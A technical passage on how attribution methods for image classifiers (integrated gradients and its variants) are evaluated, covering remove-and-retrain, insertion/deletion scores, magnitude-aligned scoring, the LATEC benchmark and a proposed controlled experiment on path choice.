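Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with unfamiliar images. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new networks should do badly. They also tried keeping only the top-ranked pixels, in which case the new networks should do well. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks, for photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101). On the original photographs, accuracy was 66.7% and 84.5%.

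| Ranking | Birds, top 90% removed | Birds, only top 10% kept | Dishes, top 90% removed | Dishes, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| IG | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 64.5 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| IG with SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 14.9 | 55.9 | 27.8 | 72.9 |

Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest reduced the new networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues concluded that IG was no better than a random guess. But in the keeping test, IG's top 10% of pixels preserved far more accuracy than a random 10%. Hooker and colleagues gave this test less weight because it didn't distinguish well between methods.

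Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain the contradiction by the sign of the attributions. Removing the highest-ranked 90% of pixels leaves those with the most negative attributions, which can be very informative. For example, suppose the scores before softmax for "husky" and "wolf" are equal, and a patch of fur then raises "husky" by 1 and "wolf" by 3. The confidence in "husky" falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the fur gets a negative attribution and stays in the image, where a new network can learn to recognise huskies by it.

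There is another possible explanation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, the missing pixels may trace the outline of a bird.

### Testing the data instead of the model

Retraining can also change which parts of the image the network relies on, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. ROAR then measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones the explained model uses.

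Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on an artificial example with 16 features, four of which carry the signal and all of which share one source of noise. Removing the 12 features without signal quickly damaged a linear model when it was not retrained. With retraining it did no damage, and they took this as the correct result. But a least-squares model gives those 12 features weight because it uses them to subtract the shared noise. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features carry no signal, but it missed the original model's dependence on them, which the test without retraining detected.

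Cai and colleagues propose a compromise that retrains only the network's final layer. In one version they keep the top-ranked pixels, and in another they remove pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better. The table gives their ImageNet results, where Expected Gradients is IG averaged over baselines drawn from the training data.

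| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 30.07 | 30.05 |

IG does well on ResNet-50, which undermines the claim that it is no better than chance. The argument is partly circular, though, because Cai and colleagues support their new tests on the grounds that the tests rank IG first, as theory predicts.

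IG nearly fails on the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suspect the straight-line path is the cause, either because of a long plateau or because contributions cancel along it. They illustrate cancellation with (x₁ − x₂)², for which IG gives both features zero between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and suggest averaging over other paths. Averaging doesn't help for this function, because moving x₁ first gives attributions of 1 and −1, moving x₂ first gives −1 and 1, and these average to zero. SmoothGrad's large improvement on Swin therefore needs another explanation, perhaps the removal of noise. Cai and colleagues did not test Guided IG or any other designed path.

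Retraining doesn't remove the preference for smooth maps either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults. On bird photographs, the retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A path could therefore score better on ROAR just by clumping the highlighted pixels together.

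### Insertion minus deletion

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffID, which needs no retraining. At each step, DiffID compares an image that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels with one that keeps only the same number of lowest-ranked pixels. Both images have lost the same number of pixels, so part of the effect of their unfamiliarity should cancel. (The printed definition creates the second image by deleting the least important pixels, which would make the two images identical and the score always zero.)

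Local path integration uses straight lines from baselines that the network treats much like the input. The paper that proposes it reports tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The "difference" columns below show the published insertion scores minus the published deletion scores.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, difference | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion | ResNet-34, difference |
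|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

On ResNet-34, IG scores better than a random ranking on insertion but worse on deletion. (The deletion score of 0.425 is also IG's insertion score on VGG-16, so it may be a copying error.) The plain gradient, which has no path, has the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores on ResNet-34, although the paper concludes that local path integration consistently does best.

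Subtraction can also hide a disagreement between the two scores. In the cow example, the difference is zero for all three rankings. Also, two images missing the same number of pixels may not be equally unusual inputs for the network, because one may have a hole in the middle and the other a scatter of dots.

### Scoring the size of attributions

Insertion, deletion and SIC depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Walker and colleagues show this by adding 10% of the largest attribution to every pixel of a map, which leaves its SIC unchanged. Their magnitude-aligned score (MAS), also used in the FRInGe tests, subtracts a penalty from the insertion score. The penalty is the gap between the pixels restored so far, measured by their share of the total absolute attribution, and the network's rescaled confidence.

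In Walker and colleagues' warplane example, the insertion scores were 0.992 for Left-IG and 0.975 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which reversed the order. They regard this as the right result because the guided backpropagation map is sharper. But a faithfulness score should not assume that a sharper map is more faithful. Guided backpropagation is also the method whose map changed too little when Pan and colleagues randomized the labels.

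The score can penalise a correct map. In the cow example, the correct map gives each patch 1/4 and scores at most 0.44. A map that gives 1/2 each to the head and the left grass, and nothing to the equally important body and right grass, scores 0.63. Its penalty is smaller because its attribution is used up exactly when the confidence reaches 1.

MAS ranks methods more consistently from image to image than the older scores do. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings was 0.63 for the insertion version of MAS, 0.48 for ordinary insertion and 0.32 for SIC. But a score that always ranked the sharpest map first would also be consistent.

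### Twenty scores for seventeen methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that measures how often such scores conflict. It covers 17 methods and 20 scores, 11 of them for faithfulness, on images and 3D data. For images, it combines three datasets with three networks. IG ranked 1st of the 17 methods on deletion, 5th on insertion, 12th on ROAD and 13th on two other faithfulness scores. Guided backpropagation ranked 1st on two faithfulness scores and last on ROAD.

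LATEC also tested whether the faithfulness scores agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. The scores agreed this much in only a third of the combinations of dataset and network for IG, but in all of them for Expected Gradients, which also had one of the best average ranks. LATEC doesn't include Guided IG, Blur IG or AGI, so it can't rank the paths. But its results show that a lead on one or two scores is weak evidence for a method, especially when the method's inventors choose the scores.

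Researchers also disagree about whether results carry over from one dataset to another. Klein and colleagues found that rankings typically generalize across datasets and networks. Gevaert and colleagues compared scores on eight datasets, found that the results varied considerably, and recommended testing each use case separately. Klein and colleagues ranked methods on each score and then averaged the ranks, which may smooth out some of the variation.

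### Cleaner pictures

Changing how a map is displayed can alter its appearance as much as changing the path. Suppose five pixels have attributions of 10, 5, 4, 3 and 2. If the largest is shown as white, with a brightness of 1, the others have a brightness of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the map looks murky. Clipping the values to the range from 4 to 5 before rescaling makes the first two pixels white and the other three black. The map now looks crisp, although the path and the gradients are the same.

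Rescaling doesn't affect scores that use only the order of the pixels, but clipping can, because it creates ties. In the AGI maps, for example, most pixels are tied after clipping. A program that computes scores from the clipped map and sorts tied pixels by position removes them row by row, as a solid block. The experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that removing a solid block does far more damage than removing scattered pixels.

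A simple map isn't necessarily faithful. In LATEC, Expected Gradients had the second-best average rank for faithfulness on images but came last on all three simplicity scores. However, Klein and colleagues distrust the simplicity scores because they treat every pixel separately and Grad-CAM's compact regions count as complex under them.

Randomizing the network's weights is a useful check on attractive maps. Kim and colleagues found that Guided IG did better than IG on this check, but part of the gap may arise because new weights change Guided IG's path as well as its gradients. IG, by contrast, multiplies every map by the same difference between image and baseline, which preserves some of the image's outlines. Gevaert and colleagues also found that the check's results vary between datasets.

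People's judgements can help evaluate attribution maps if researchers ask the right question. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish asking people whether an explanation makes sense from testing whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour. To test a path method, researchers could show participants its attribution map for a photo of a cow on grass and ask what the network would predict if sand replaced the grass. A map showing a crisp cow on a dark background would lead participants to expect no change, and they would be wrong if the network relied on the grass.

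### An experiment that changes only the path

Most published comparisons change several things at once, such as the path, the baseline and the number of steps. A cleaner experiment would use networks whose dependence on the image is known. Gevaert and colleagues describe a suitable dataset by Yang and Kim (2019), who pasted objects into background scenes and trained networks to recognise either the object or the scene. The experiment could run as follows:

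1. Train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene.
2. Swap the objects and the scenes separately to confirm what each network uses.
3. Compute maps along the straight line and along the new path, from the same baseline. For Blur IG, the straight line must also start from the most blurred image. For AGI, it must start from the same adversarial example, and both maps must multiply each gradient by the pixel's movement.
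4. Use the same number of steps for both paths, enough to bring both completeness errors below 1%. Guided IG will probably determine this number.
5. Without clipping or blurring the maps, measure the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object.

The useful measure is how much the share of attribution on the object changes between the two networks. Suppose the straight line puts 50% of the attribution on the object for the object network and 35% for the scene network. A new path that gives 80% and 70% has a much better localization score on the object network, but it distinguishes the two networks less well (10 points instead of 15) because it has mainly made the object stand out in both. If the new path gives 80% and 20%, the maps have become more faithful.

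A third network should need the object and the scene together, because the paths divide credit differently when a network depends on both. There is no single correct division, but a negligible change in the weights shouldn't move nearly all the credit from one to the other.
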